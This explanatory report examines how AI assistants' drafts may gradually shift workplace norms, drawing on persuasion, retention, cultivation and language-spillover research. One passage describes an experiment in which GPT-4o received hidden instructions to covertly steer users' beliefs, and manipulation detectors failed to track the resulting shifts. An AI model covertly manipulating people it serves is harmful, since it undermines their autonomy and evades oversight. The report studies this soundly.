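# How AI systems influence an organisation's norms and beliefs over time

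## Organisational norms and beliefs, and what it means for AI to influence them

Organisational norms are the informal rules people follow at work, such as how fast to answer a client, whether to contradict a manager in a meeting, and what to tell a customer when something has gone wrong. Together with the beliefs behind them, they make up much of what people call an organisation's culture. Members have always learned them mainly from one another. Since late 2022, many members have also worked with AI assistants, programs that produce text on request. One assistant may draft a firm's letters, summarise its files and answer its employees' questions. The text it produces has a particular tone and degree of candour, and reflects an attitude to risk. Each exchange may have little effect on the reader, but a workforce can have thousands of them in a month, and together they could change what staff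 believe and what they expect of each other.

### What a norm is

The word "norm" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) distinguishes descriptive norms, which are what most people do, from injunctive norms, which are what most people approve or disapprove of. The two often coincide, but people follow descriptive norms because common behaviour is evidence of what is sensible, and injunctive norms because others reward or penalise them socially.

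Their first experiment separated the two. Visitors returning to their cars in a hospital garage found a handbill under the windscreen wiper and no bin nearby. The researchers had either littered the floor or cleaned it. In the littered garage, 41% of drivers dropped the handbill, compared with 11% in the clean one. In half of the trials, an actor drew attention to the floor by dropping a handbill in front of the driver. The difference was larger in those trials (54% against 6%) than in the others (32% against 14%). Most people disapprove of littering, and nothing in the garage changed that, so the difference came from the evidence of what others did, which had more effect when something drew attention to it. The subjects were strangers to one another and each made a single choice, so the experiment leaves open how such an effect builds up among colleagues.

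The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account of why people conform. In her account, a person follows a social norm when she expects others to follow it (an empirical expectation), believes others think people ought to follow it (a normative expectation), and prefers to follow it on condition that both hold. Asking for a salary in line with one's education meets these conditions, because nobody would try it in a firm where they expected pay to follow seniority. People would brush their teeth in the morning whatever their neighbours did, so that is not a social norm. A norm is therefore a rule of behaviour that members of a group follow because they believe others follow it and expect them to as well.

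A norm can therefore differ from the private opinions of the people who keep it. In one study that the encyclopedia cites, every landlord interviewed was willing to let a flat to an unmarried couple, but the landlords guessed that only half of other landlords would. Social scientists use the term pluralistic ignorance for cases like this, where people misjudge what others think and may act on the misjudgement. Behaviour alone can also mislead. Among the Ik, whom the anthropologist Colin Turnbull described during a famine, hunters went out alone so that they would not have to share their prey. An observer would have seen no sharing, even though the hunters went out alone because of the norm of sharing. So to find out whether AI has changed a norm, a researcher has to ask people about each other as well as about themselves.

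### Schein's three levels of culture

Schein (2010), in *Organizational Culture and Leadership*, divides a culture into three levels by visibility, and norms belong to the middle level.

Artefacts, the top level, are whatever a visitor can see or hear, including the office, the forms of address, the stories people tell and the letters the firm sends out. They are easy to observe but hard to interpret. The next level down consists of espoused beliefs and values, which members state when asked why they act as they do. Members can sincerely hold these beliefs without acting on them. Schein's example is Hewlett-Packard, which espoused teamwork and consensus while engineers in its computer division found they had to be competitive and political to get ahead.

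The lowest level consists of what Schein calls basic underlying assumptions, which are beliefs so widely shared in an organisation that members act on them without stating or defending them. In Schein's example, sales fall in a young company and a manager proposes more advertising. Her colleagues at first treat this as her opinion, which they may dispute. They try it, and together they see sales recover. If advertising keeps working, the belief that it works becomes a shared value, and later seems so obvious that people forget anyone ever doubted it. Beliefs that no result can test, such as moral ones, may become assumptions through what Schein calls social validation, in which members confirm the belief to each other and feel comfortable when they abide by it.

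Shared assumptions are hard to change because the people who hold them confirm them for one another, whereas someone who holds an odd assumption alone will eventually notice that others don't share it. These assumptions also affect what people perceive. Managers who assume that employees are lazy see a person sitting quietly at a desk as idle, while managers who assume the opposite see the same person as thinking. Those who assume laziness also refuse requests to work from home and tighten controls.

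An assistant's drafts enter at the top level, as artefacts. A firm's outgoing letters can change the day the software arrives, without any change in what staff believe. It is harder to tell whether repeated drafts affect the lower levels. Schein's account suggests that they could if staff keep sending the drafts and no customer objects, because staff may come to see the wording as the normal way to write such letters. This is an inference from his theory, which he built for proposals by human leaders.

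### How members pass a culture on

Herrmann (2026) argues in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* that managers' written rules take effect only to the extent that they become part of everyday practice. Daily work depends more on conventions, which are patterns of behaviour that develop gradually and that a group expects its members to keep because they have proved useful for coordination. He sees a decisive role in this for informal talk, which has no fixed time, place, purpose or list of participants.

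A new member of a customer-service team learns its norms by hearing colleagues discuss an angry caller, noticing which replies the team leader praises, and copying the last good letter in the folder. Routines keep these norms going when individuals leave, and documents carry some of them as well. Schein's *Coming to a New Awareness of Organizational Culture* (MIT Sloan Management Review) counts charters, orientation materials and stories among a culture's visible artefacts. It defines culture as the assumptions that have worked well enough for a group to teach them to newcomers as correct. People pick up a new group's norms fairly easily, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes of students who become faculty members.

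An AI assistant can be part of most of these channels. It may write the letter that the newcomer copies, or answer a question she would otherwise have asked a colleague. In Herrmann's view, conventions about AI emerge from the same informal negotiation as other conventions, and that process matters more once an AI agent can take part in it.

### The parts of a workplace AI system

Four components determine what such an assistant writes. The central one is a language model, a program that a developer has fitted to a very large body of text and then adjusted so that its answers suit the people who rate them. The same model may serve thousands of firms. The second is a set of standing instructions that the software places before every request, such as to use the firm's house style or never to promise a refund. The company or person that deploys the system and sets these instructions is its operator.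 The third, which many systems have, is access to documents. The software searches the firm's files and gives the model the passages that seem relevant. The fourth is memory, notes that the software keeps from earlier exchanges and adds to later ones.

When an employee asks for a reply to a complaint, the software combines the instructions, the retrieved passages, any stored notes and the complaint into one text, and the model generates a draft from it. If the draft is cautious, the caution may come from the model's training, a line the operator wrote a year ago, old letters in the archive, or the employee's own past corrections, and nobody can tell which from the draft alone.

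Some systems lack some of the four parts, or have parts the firm does not control. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) reports on a Goldman Sachs survey of small-business owners in the United States. Among those who used AI, 86% relied on standalone chatbots, 54% on AI features inside software they already had, and 12% on custom-built tools. The owners were graduates of a Goldman Sachs training programme, so they do not represent small firms in general. When an owner opens a public chatbot and writes no instructions, the vendor's defaults determine most of what an operator would otherwise decide.

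About a quarter of American businesses now use AI in some part of their work. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which restates Census Bureau data, gives 24.6% for the survey of 21 September to 4 October 2026, up from 17.3% in November 2025. These figures depend on how the question is worded. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), the survey asked only about AI "in producing goods or services" until November 2025, when the bureau widened the question to any business function. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) gives a much higher figure, with more than half of businesses paying for an AI product in September 2026. The size of the gap suggests that the two figures describe different sets of firms.

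Counting firms also understates how many people are exposed to AI, since large firms use it more. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper covering the months around the turn of the year, reports that 18% of firms used AI in a business function, but these firms accounted for 32% of employment. In 23% of firms, workers used AI for their own tasks, sometimes without the firm having formally adopted it. The most common generative AI tasks were writing, document analysis and information search, which depend heavily on the choice of words and emphasis.

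### Cumulative influence

Cumulative influence is a change in beliefs or norms that many interactions produce together. Unlike persuasion as usually understood, it does not require any of those interactions to aim to persuade. For example, an assistant that drafts replies to complaints can lead staff to think their firm should be slower to admit mistakes without ever arguing for it. This can happen if draft after draft is slow to admit mistakes and some of each draft's effect on the reader lasts until the next one arrives.

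Discussions of AI and workplace culture tend to confuse AI's influence on an organisation's norms and beliefs with two other kinds of change. One is change in the norms about using AI, such as whether staff may use an assistant, whether they should disclose it, and whether a colleague who pastes in a draft unread has done something wrong. Many firms leave these questions to custom. In the Goldman Sachs survey, which drew 2,473 responses, around 74% of owners who used AI had no formal policy on how employees might use it, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026).

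AI can also change norms by making work cheaper and faster. If a reply that took twenty minutes now takes two, customers and managers may come to expect an answer within the hour and see an employee who takes a day as negligent. This norm would arise whatever the AI's drafts contained.

The main subject here is change caused by the content of what the AI writes. Suppose two similar firms use AI assistants of equal speed and price. One assistant drafts letters that admit faults at once, and the other drafts letters that promise an investigation. If the two workforces later differ in their views on candour, the content of the drafts is probably the cause. Changes that both firms share, such as quicker replies, probably come from the assistants' speed or mere presence.

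In practice, the three kinds of change affect one another. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026), a review of research on groups that combine people and machines, argues that algorithmic recommendations gain authority through organisational practices such as delegation and formal rules. A rule that every reply must start from the assistant's draft is a norm about using AI, and it gives more influence to whatever the drafts contain.

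An organisation can also influence the AI system, as when a cautious firm writes cautious instructions. Hümmer, Shyiramunda and Cummings-Koether (2025), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence and Culture*, treat the influence as two-way. They criticise most existing studies for measuring attitudes only once, which cannot show how norms change with continued exposure. They propose a study in three waves over five months but illustrate it with synthetic data, so the gap they describe remains.

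This influence can be helpful or harmful. An assistant may correct a false belief about what the law requires, or introduce a better practice than the one a team inherited. It might also help members see their own hidden assumptions. Schein thinks that when two people's hidden assumptions collide, probably only a third party or some cross-cultural experience can bring them into the open. A system trained on text from far outside the firm could conceivably act as that third party. The same system could also introduce an error and repeat it to everybody. Whether a shift is an improvement depends on the belief and the evidence for it, not on the size of the shift.

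### An invented firm

Suppose a customer-service firm has 200 employees who all draft their replies with the same AI assistant. The firm and its numbers are imaginary, but it is not unusual for firms of this size to use AI. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) charts Census Bureau data in which 33.5% of American firms with 100 to 249 employees use AI, averaged over six surveys.

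Its staff rate, from 0 to 100, how far they support admitting a fault to the customer at once, and the average is 80. Independent readers then score a large sample of the assistant's drafts on the same scale, according to the view each draft implies, and give an average of 50. A typical draft expresses regret for the inconvenience and promises to look into the matter, but doesn't say whose fault it was. This 30-point gap could have arisen without anyone intending it.

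It is also unclear which number is better. Admitting a fault immediately is honest when the fault is certain, but it can mislead a customer when nobody has checked what happened.

The average of 80 measures personal opinions, which do not amount to a norm on Bicchieri's account. To identify a norm, the firm would also have to ask employees how many of their colleagues admit faults immediately, and what they think those colleagues expect of them. The average also hides the spread of opinion. All 200 people might be at 80, or 160 might be at 100 and 40 at zero, in which case a sizeable minority already disagrees with the rule. The letters the firm sends are a separate measure. If staff send the drafts unedited, the letters will score 50 from the first day, while the average opinion is still 80.

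## How repeated influence differs from persuasion in one conversation

Whether average opinion in the invented firm moves from 80 towards the drafts' 50 depends on how far a month of drafts shifts a reader's opinion and how much of that shift lasts until the next month. Persuasion experiments have measured both quantities, though not for office letters. They study single-conversation persuasion, the change in one person's stated view from before to after one exchange, usually with an AI system that the researchers have told to argue for a position. These experiments are large and most have control groups, so they provide the best starting values available.

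### Rating a view, talking, and rating it again

In a typical experiment, a participant rates agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, exchanges messages with an AI system for around ten minutes, and rates the statement again. The researchers randomly assign other participants to a control group, whose members discuss an unrelated topic or have no conversation. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings. Without a control group, researchers could mistake other changes in ratings for persuasion. For instance, people who give an unusually high first rating tend to give a lower second one, whatever happens in between.

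Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran experiments of this kind with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, 19 language models and 707 political issues. One version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by nearly 12 points. Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of having a conversation. Talking to GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points (41%) further than reading its message, so the message alone must have moved them by about 7 points. Reading a message is closer to office work, where employees often read an assistant's text without debating it.

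Much of the effect seems to come from factual claims. Of the strategies researchers prompted the models to use, supplying facts and evidence worked best, and each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested this with Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Belief fell by 10.9 points when the AI argued from evidence, but by only 3.8 when it was told to persuade without evidence or reasoning.

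A draft reply to a complaint doesn't argue for or against admitting faults, so it is closer to the version without evidence, though even in that version the AI told participants that their theory was false. One draft probably has a far smaller effect on its reader's opinion than the effects measured in persuasion experiments, and it could have none.

### How much of the change lasts

Retention is the share of an immediate change that remains at a later measurement. Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants from their first 2025 experiment again after a month and found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

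*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) includes a longer follow-up. The study compared AI systems with online crowd workers, champion debaters and professional fundraisers. In September 2026 the researchers contacted everyone the AI systems or the humans had tried to persuade, and 2,782 people rated the same political statements again, a median of ten months after their conversations. In this group, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with 14% of it remaining. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points, so the true remaining effect could be close to zero. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The researchers registered the main experiments in advance, but not this follow-up.

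The same project also measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave 21 pence more than the control group. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered participants a new £1 and found no detectable effect on what they gave, so one conversation apparently did not create a habit of donating.

Conversations with an AI can reduce belief in conspiracy theories for at least two months. Costello, Pennycook and Rand introduced the method in 2024. In their experiments, participants described a theory they believed and an AI answered their specific reasons. Belief fell by 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations, which is large for research on persuasion, and the effects had not changed substantively two months later. In newer work by Costello and colleagues, belief fell by 14.6 points after a conversation of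 this kind, compared with 1.4 in a control group that discussed something else. That comparison covers only the minutes after the conversation, so the evidence for durability still comes from the 2024 experiments.

The difference may arise because conspiracy theories make factual claims. Someone who learns why a piece of evidence is wrong may never hear a good reply to the correction, whereas people keep hearing arguments on both sides of a policy question. If so, some changes of mind would last longer than others within one firm. A belief that the law requires a written apology could change once and stay changed, while an opinion on how candid to be with customers might drift back. This explanation is a guess, because the experiments also differed in their models, participants and delays.

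Moral judgements are closer to norms than conspiracy theories or policy opinions are. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports effects on moral judgements that were still present after 14 to 16 days. But only 47 people took part in the follow-up, and two weeks is short compared with how long workplace norms last.

### Studies with repeated sessions

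The persistence of an effect after one conversation does not show what more conversations would add. Many participants in the 2026 comparison with human experts returned for further sessions, but within each study every session covered a different issue. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or compound the effects.

In two studies, the same people talked to an AI repeatedly over several weeks. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,080 conversations from 770 Italian adults, who each talked to one of four models once a week for four weeks. Each person kept the same model and the same topic (climate change, anxiety about mathematics, or health misinformation). This design is closer to cumulative influence than a series of unrelated debates would be, because all four conversations bear on the same beliefs.

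After each session, participants rated from 1 to 100 how much the conversation had changed their opinion and how convinced they still were of their initial arguments. Before every chat, they completed a questionnaire on their trust in language models. Carrillo and colleagues published the data as a resource for other researchers and did not report whether opinion change grew or shrank from week to week.

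The study's design also limits what later analysis can show. The question about change doesn't record direction, so a person who moved ten points one way and then ten points back could report two changes despite ending where they began. Every participant talked to an AI, so there is no comparison group to show how views would have changed without one. The interface encouraged participants to challenge the model, which an ordinary office tool does not do. Of the 2,644 people who registered, the final dataset includes only those who completed every session and passed the quality checks, so it may exclude people who dropped out because the conversations irritated them.

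The other study, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026), does report changes over time. In it, 67 people attended sessions in weeks 0, 2 and 4. In each session they judged whether four news items were real or fake, discussed the items with a chatbot built on GPT-4o, and judged them again. They then judged new items on their own.

Talking to the chatbot raised participants' accuracy on the items they discussed by about 21 percentage points on average, but did not make them better at the task on their own. Their accuracy on new items straight after the AI session was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, almost entirely because they missed more fakes. Accuracy at the start of each session, before any help, showed no significant change. Participants seem to have recovered between sessions, and the researchers suggest that short-term dependence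 or fatigue may explain the decline.

The researchers also counted phrases in the transcripts. Expressions of agreement with the AI, such as "you're right", rose from 23.0% of conversational behaviour to 28.5% over the month. (The paper elsewhere gives the starting figure as 20.9%.) Expressions of independent thinking stayed at around 7%. Most of the rise in agreement came between the first and second sessions, and the further rise by week 4 was not statistically significant.

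Participants may have come to agree with the AI more because they learned that it was usually right, rather than because they became more deferential. The researchers had removed the items that the AI misjudged before the study began, so its advice was reliable. The study also had no group that did the same tasks without AI. It supports the modest claim that people's manner towards an AI can change within a few sessions, but each session used different news items, so it does not show that the AI's influence on any one belief accumulated.

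### How small changes add up

In the absence of a direct test, simple arithmetic shows what accumulation would require. Suppose that each month of use adds d points to a person's shift, and that a share r of the existing shift survives to the next month. After one month the shift is d. After two months it is d + rd, after three it is d + rd + r²d, and so on. If r is less than 1, the total approaches a limit:

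limit = d / (1 − r)

The table uses d = 3, a number chosen only for illustration.

| Share surviving each month (r) | Shift after 3 months | Shift after 12 months | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4.7 points | 5.0 points | 5 points |
| 0.8 | 7.3 points | 14.0 points | 15 points |
| 0.9 | 8.1 points | 21.5 points | 30 points |

In the invented firm, average support for admitting faults at once would eventually fall from 80 to 75 if r were 0.4, and to 50 if r were 0.9. The monthly effect is the same in both cases, so retention accounts for the whole difference. A short trial could easily miss this, because after three months the two cases would be only 3.4 points apart. By then support would have almost stopped falling in the first case but would still have 22 points to fall in the second.

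The monthly effect is also hard to measure in a one-day experiment. Three points a month is roughly a tenth of a point a day. If ratings vary between people with a standard deviation of 15 points, an experiment would need about 350,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 points. An experiment on one day's drafts would almost certainly find no effect, whether or not the drafts were slowly changing views at the firm, so a null result would be little evidence either way.

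The formula applies the same retention rate, r, every month, but the follow-ups suggest that this is wrong. If 40% of an effect survived each month, about 0.01% would be left after ten months, but the comparison with human experts found 14%. To leave 14% after ten months, a constant rate would have to be 82% a month, about twice the rate the 2025 study measured after one month. The two results come from different experiments, but together they suggest that much of a change fades quickly and the rest fades slowly.

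Under that pattern, the total is larger than one calculated from the one-month figure alone. If 40% of each dose remains after one month and that share falls in a straight line to 14% after ten months, eleven monthly doses of 3 points would add up to about 11 points. That is more than the 5 points under a constant r of 0.4, but still far below 30. This calculation also assumes that opinions shifted by office drafts would fade like those shifted by political argument, which nobody has established.

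The dose can't stay constant for long, because a draft that implies a score of 50 has no obvious way to pull a reader below 50. With d = 5 and r = 0.9, however, the formula would take the firm's average down to 30. A more plausible rule is that each month closes a tenth of the remaining gap between the reader's score and the score the drafts imply. The first month still moves the average by 3 points, but later months move it less. The limit of the total shift becomes 4.7 points at r = 0.4 and 15.8 at r = 0.9, so at high retention this correction removes almost half of the predicted shift.

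If people got used to an AI's text, it would influence them less as it became familiar. In the month-long misinformation study, the gain from talking to the AI showed no steady decline. It was 22 points in week 0, 15 in week 2 and 26 in week 4. But three sessions on new topics are a weak test of whether people get used to the text. An employee who has read four hundred similar apologies may stop noticing the wording, which would weaken its influence, or may come to treat it as the normal way to apologise, which would strengthen it.

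People also seem to differ in how they respond. Using written answers from the start and end of the same month-long study, Rani and colleagues classed 27% of participants as gaining confidence in the AI and 12% as growing more sceptical. These categories are loose, since the paper quotes the same remarks from one participant as an example of both scepticism and dependency. Still, an average could hide some employees who change a lot and others who react against the tool.

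The formula leaves out opposition to the drafts. In a firm, a manager may rewrite them, or a customer may complain about an evasive letter. If such opposing influences push opinion back by 2 points a month, the net dose falls from 3 points to 1, and the limit at r = 0.9 falls from 30 points to 10.

Warning readers might also help them resist influence, but the evidence is mixed. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports a protective effect from giving some participants a general warning before a chat in which an AI tried to change their views. When Costello and colleagues told believers in conspiracy theories that the AI would try to change their minds, belief still fell by 9.1 points. That was not detectably less than without the warning, though the study could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points. Both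 warnings concerned an AI that was trying to persuade, and it is less clear what an employee should guard against when the assistant is only drafting a letter.

Having other people who share a belief may protect it less than one would expect. In the same research, participants whose friends and family largely shared their conspiracy theory still moved by 7.3 points relative to the control group. But they answered alone at a computer and did not have to defend the new view to colleagues afterwards.

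The formula also treats each employee separately and counts only what people read. It leaves out the effect of writing with an AI's suggestions, and that colleagues may pass changed views on to one another. Both could make the real shift larger. The calculation is most useful for showing which quantities matter. Of these, retention over several months of continued exposure has the least evidence.

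### Television as an older test

Communication researchers faced a similar problem with television. In *Living with Television* (1976), George Gerbner and Larry Gross argued that television affects viewers mainly through years of exposure to similar stories, which bring their picture of the world closer to the one on screen. Gerbner called this process cultivation. Violence is much more common in television drama than in most people's lives, so Gerbner and Gross asked people to estimate, among other things, their own chances of encountering it. Heavy viewers gave higher estimates than light viewers.

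Later meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, found a consistent but small association. In 1997, Michael Morgan and James Shanahan estimated the average correlation between viewing and such beliefs at about 0.09. In 2021, after five decades of research, they and Erik Hermann estimated it at about 0.11. At a correlation of 0.1, differences in viewing account for about 1% of the variation in beliefs.

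Even this small association may not be an effect of television. Anthony Doob and Glenn Macdonald found in Toronto in 1979 that people in high-crime neighbourhoods both watched more television and were more afraid of crime. Once they took neighbourhood into account, little overall relationship between viewing and fear remained. A survey of AI use at work would have the same problem. If employees who rely heavily on an assistant are more cautious about admitting faults, the assistant may have made them cautious, or cautious people may prefer to start from a draft it has written.

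Gerbner and his colleagues argued that comparing light and heavy television viewers understates television's total effect. When nearly everyone watches, light viewers absorb its picture of the world too, partly from other people. The argument applies well to a firm in which all 200 employees use the same assistant. Comparing heavy and light users there could show no difference even if the norms and beliefs of the whole firm had shifted.

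Cultivation research is a good reason to take slow influence seriously, but it does not support the larger numbers in the table. Viewers who watched television drama for decades did not simply adopt its picture of the world. An assistant's drafts may influence employees more than a programme influences viewers, because employees send the drafts under their own names, or less, because each draft concerns a customer they will soon forget.

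### The two kinds of influence compared

Persuasion experiments normally give the AI a position to argue for, whereas cumulative influence may have no aim behind it. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In some conditions the model had hidden instructions to steer them, either for the benefit of the system's owner or for their own good. The researchers tried four existing methods for detecting manipulation or rating persuasive language, and none of the scores correlated with how far people's beliefs had moved. Checking an assistant's text for manipulative tactics is therefore an unreliable guide to its influence, even when someone has given it an aim.

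*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and the combinations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most. A firm that surveyed only its staff's opinions could miss a change in what they do, or find a change in opinion that never affects their work.

| | Single-conversation persuasion | Cumulative influence |
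|---|---|---|
| Aim | Usually a chosen position, which the AI may argue for openly or covertly | None required; a consistent slant in tone or emphasis may be enough |
| Unit changed | One person's view on one question, and sometimes one decision | Beliefs and habits across a workforce, including what members expect of each other |
| Time scale | Minutes, with possible traces weeks or months later | Months or years |
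| Visibility to the person | High when the AI argues openly, low when its instructions conceal an incentive | Usually low, because each step is small and the text looks like ordinary work |
| Suitable measurement | Ratings before and after, a randomised control group, and a later follow-up of both opinion and behaviour | Repeated measurements over many months in comparable groups with different assistants or none, covering opinions, conduct and expectations of colleagues |

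## How AI wording enters people's speech and opinions

Suppose an employee at the invented firm asks the assistant to draft a reply to a complaint about a late delivery. As usual, the draft includes an apology for the inconvenience and a promise to look into the matter. She changes a word or two and sends it. After some weeks of similar drafts, she uses the same phrases on the telephone without the assistant's help. When a new colleague asks what to do about late deliveries, she tells him, "We say we'll look into it," now using a phrase from the drafts to describe what the firm does.

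Researchers have studied parts of this sequence, mostly in separate experiments lasting less than two hours. Nobody appears to have followed the same employees from the first draft to the conversation with the new colleague.

### Editing a draft

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) found that an AI assistant can change the order of the steps in writing. Psychologists usually describe a writer as thinking of an idea, putting it into words, writing it down and then evaluating the result. The researchers interviewed 19 people who had just written a short opinion piece with AI autocomplete, playing back a recording of each session to prompt their recall, and analysed logs from 1,291 sessions. Suggestions appeared whenever the writer paused, typically after two seconds, and often before the writer had worked out what to say. Writers therefore spent much of their effort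 judging suggested sentences, and then built on the ideas in them.

A topic that appeared in the AI's suggestions was more likely to appear in the finished essay, even after the researchers accounted for suggested text that writers had accepted directly. Part of this association may exist because the writer's own text shapes the suggestions, since the model continues whatever the writer has typed. Writers still felt in full control because they could change any word.

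Editing may therefore remove less of an assistant's influence than it seems to. An employee who replaces the assistant's standard apology with a warmer one has changed the wording, but she may still be accepting the draft's premise that the firm should express regret. Nothing in the draft prompted her to ask whether the firm was at fault.

### Lexical alignment and framing

People in conversation tend to adopt each other's words, which linguists call lexical alignment. If one person calls an object a mug, the other will probably do the same. Over repeated exchanges they may settle on a fixed name, or "conceptual pact", which makes it easier for them to understand each other.

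People also adopt chatbots' wording, and they can keep using it after the chat ends. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024, since extended with newer data), 496 native English speakers played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. For each item, the chatbot used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random. When participants described the pictures aloud during the game, they used the chatbot's word 61% of the time and the alternative 17% of the time. After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures without the chatbot, and still used its word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 15 participants said afterwards that they had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

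Calling a mistake an "inconvenience" describes what the customer experienced and leaves out what the firm did. A team that discusses its complaints as inconveniences has less occasion to ask who made the mistake. Psychologists call this a framing effect: the description of a situation changes what people attend to and so what they conclude. *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations* (Liu, Lee and Bai, 2026) cites research in which people preferred different policies on crime depending on whether a text described it as a "virus" or a "beast".

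Their own experiment shows a similar effect with an assistant's suggestions. 672 people evaluated two applicants for a financial analyst job in writing, using autocomplete that suggested short phrases. For the female applicant, Jennifer, some participants were shown stereotypically masculine descriptions such as "analytical" and "ambitious", while others were shown stereotypically feminine or neutral ones. Those shown the masculine words rated her as more competent, favoured her as leader and offered her a higher salary, which the researchers considered a fairer direction. However, they were also less willing to work with her.

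### From the assistant to a conversation between people

Wording has to reach other people to affect a norm. Spillover is an effect of using AI that appears later, when people deal with each other without the AI. Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024) tested for it in *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, in a setting close to the invented firm. In their first experiment, 97 people on a university campus, mostly students, used ChatGPT to answer five customer complaints, including one about films that buffered endlessly. The researchers randomly gave each participant an assistant with standing instructions either to be warm and reassuring or to be formal, keep to company policy and avoid expressing emotion. The assistant opened each task with a one-sentence draft and two possible refinements, and participants typed about one further request per complaint.

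The instructions led the assistants to use different words. The word "sorry" was shown to 35 users of the warm assistant and 3 of the formal one. "Investigation" was shown to 23 users of the formal assistant and 2 of the warm one.

Immediately afterwards, each participant had a face-to-face interview of about five minutes with an experimenter who did not know which assistant they had used. The experimenter asked about the task, not the AI. One question was what approach a real customer-service team should agree on for answering complaints, so participants were describing something close to a norm.

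Participants' speech was bound to share some words with the AI's text, since anyone who discusses complaints will say "issue" and "response". To distinguish this overlap from influence, Riedl and colleagues used a permutation test, which compares real data with many artificial versions made by shuffling. They counted how many words in each interview utterance had appeared in the text from the participant's own assistant. They then counted again using the text shown to a randomly chosen participant who had used the other assistant, and repeated this swap 2,000 times. If the assistant's style had no effect on speech, the real count should have been similar to the swapped counts.

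The average utterance shared slightly more words with the participant's own AI text (3.00) than with the swapped text (2.79). If style made no difference, a gap this large would arise in about 2% of shuffles (one-sided p = 0.0185). The result held when the researchers removed utterances that mentioned the AI. A regression that adjusted for utterance length and differences between speakers estimated a 16% increase in reuse (95% confidence interval about 1% to 36%).

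Riedl and colleagues overstate this when they describe it as roughly one additional word in a typical 20-word utterance. The raw gap is 0.21 words, or one extra word in about every five utterances. Even 16% of 2.79 words is less than half a word.

The swap may also have changed more than the assistant's style. A participant who typed "reimburse" would probably have received a draft containing it, and might then have said it in the interview because it was her own word from the start. Text shown to someone else would lack that match, whatever its tone. Comparing participants with others who had used the same assistant would help show how much of the gap this explains.

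To test participants' views more directly, the researchers had them write down, before and after using ChatGPT, what strategies a customer-service team should adopt. The later answers of people who had used the same assistant were no more alike than chance would predict (p = 0.442). The answers were short and varied a great deal between people, so the test could easily have missed a real effect, and analyses the researchers added afterwards gave mixed results. The experiment is reasonable evidence that a little of an assistant's vocabulary carries over into a conversation a few minutes later, but it did not find that people who had used the formal assistant wanted a more formal firm.

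### A voice that gives clues to a team

In the second experiment by Riedl and colleagues, twenty teams of three or four people (69 in all) each spent 40 minutes on a puzzle over a video call. They had to work out the rules behind the symbols on a set of treasure chests. The symbols had no standard names, so each team had to develop its own vocabulary. Every five to seven minutes, a voice introduced as an AI "Puzzle Master" gave a recorded clue. The researchers varied whether the clues were helpful and whether the voice sounded human or robotic, with five teams in each combination.

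They then measured how often a team used the voice's term for an object rather than another term, comparing objects the voice had just named with objects it had not. For the puzzle's main objects, hearing the term raised its use by 6 percentage points on average. The estimates imply a rise of about 15 points with a helpful human voice, 11 with an unhelpful human voice, 6 with a helpful robotic voice and almost nothing with an unhelpful robotic one. For the minor objects, teams that received unhelpful clues became about 11 points more likely to use the voice's terms, while teams that received helpful clues became 16 points less likely. The researchers see the increase with unhelpful clues as a sign of influence that people do not notice, but they tracked only two minor objects, so the result may not mean much.

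Teams varied a great deal. One said "diamonds" all seven times it mentioned the gems in the first fifteen minutes. After the voice gave a useless clue containing the word "gems", the team said "gem" all eight times it mentioned them before the next clue. Another team trusted its assistant but kept saying "heartbreak" for what the voice called a "quadruple bypass".

The AI also led teams to spend more time discussing whatever it had just mentioned, as one would expect when people are waiting for clues.

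The results for shared thinking and cohesion are weaker. The researchers surveyed members about their team's strategies and measured how closely teammates' answers agreed. Agreement was strongest with the unhelpful robotic voice and weakest with the unhelpful human one. The paper reports a significant difference between the four conditions (F(3,65) = 5.5, p = 0.041), but these figures conflict, because that F value corresponds to a p of about 0.002.

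The researchers measured cohesion by counting pronouns. Teams with a helpful human voice often said "we", while teams with an unhelpful human voice seldom did. The researchers also judged cohesion strongest in teams with the unhelpful robotic voice, and suggest that those teams united against an outsider. They report no statistical test for these findings, and with five teams in each condition, one talkative group could produce such a pattern.

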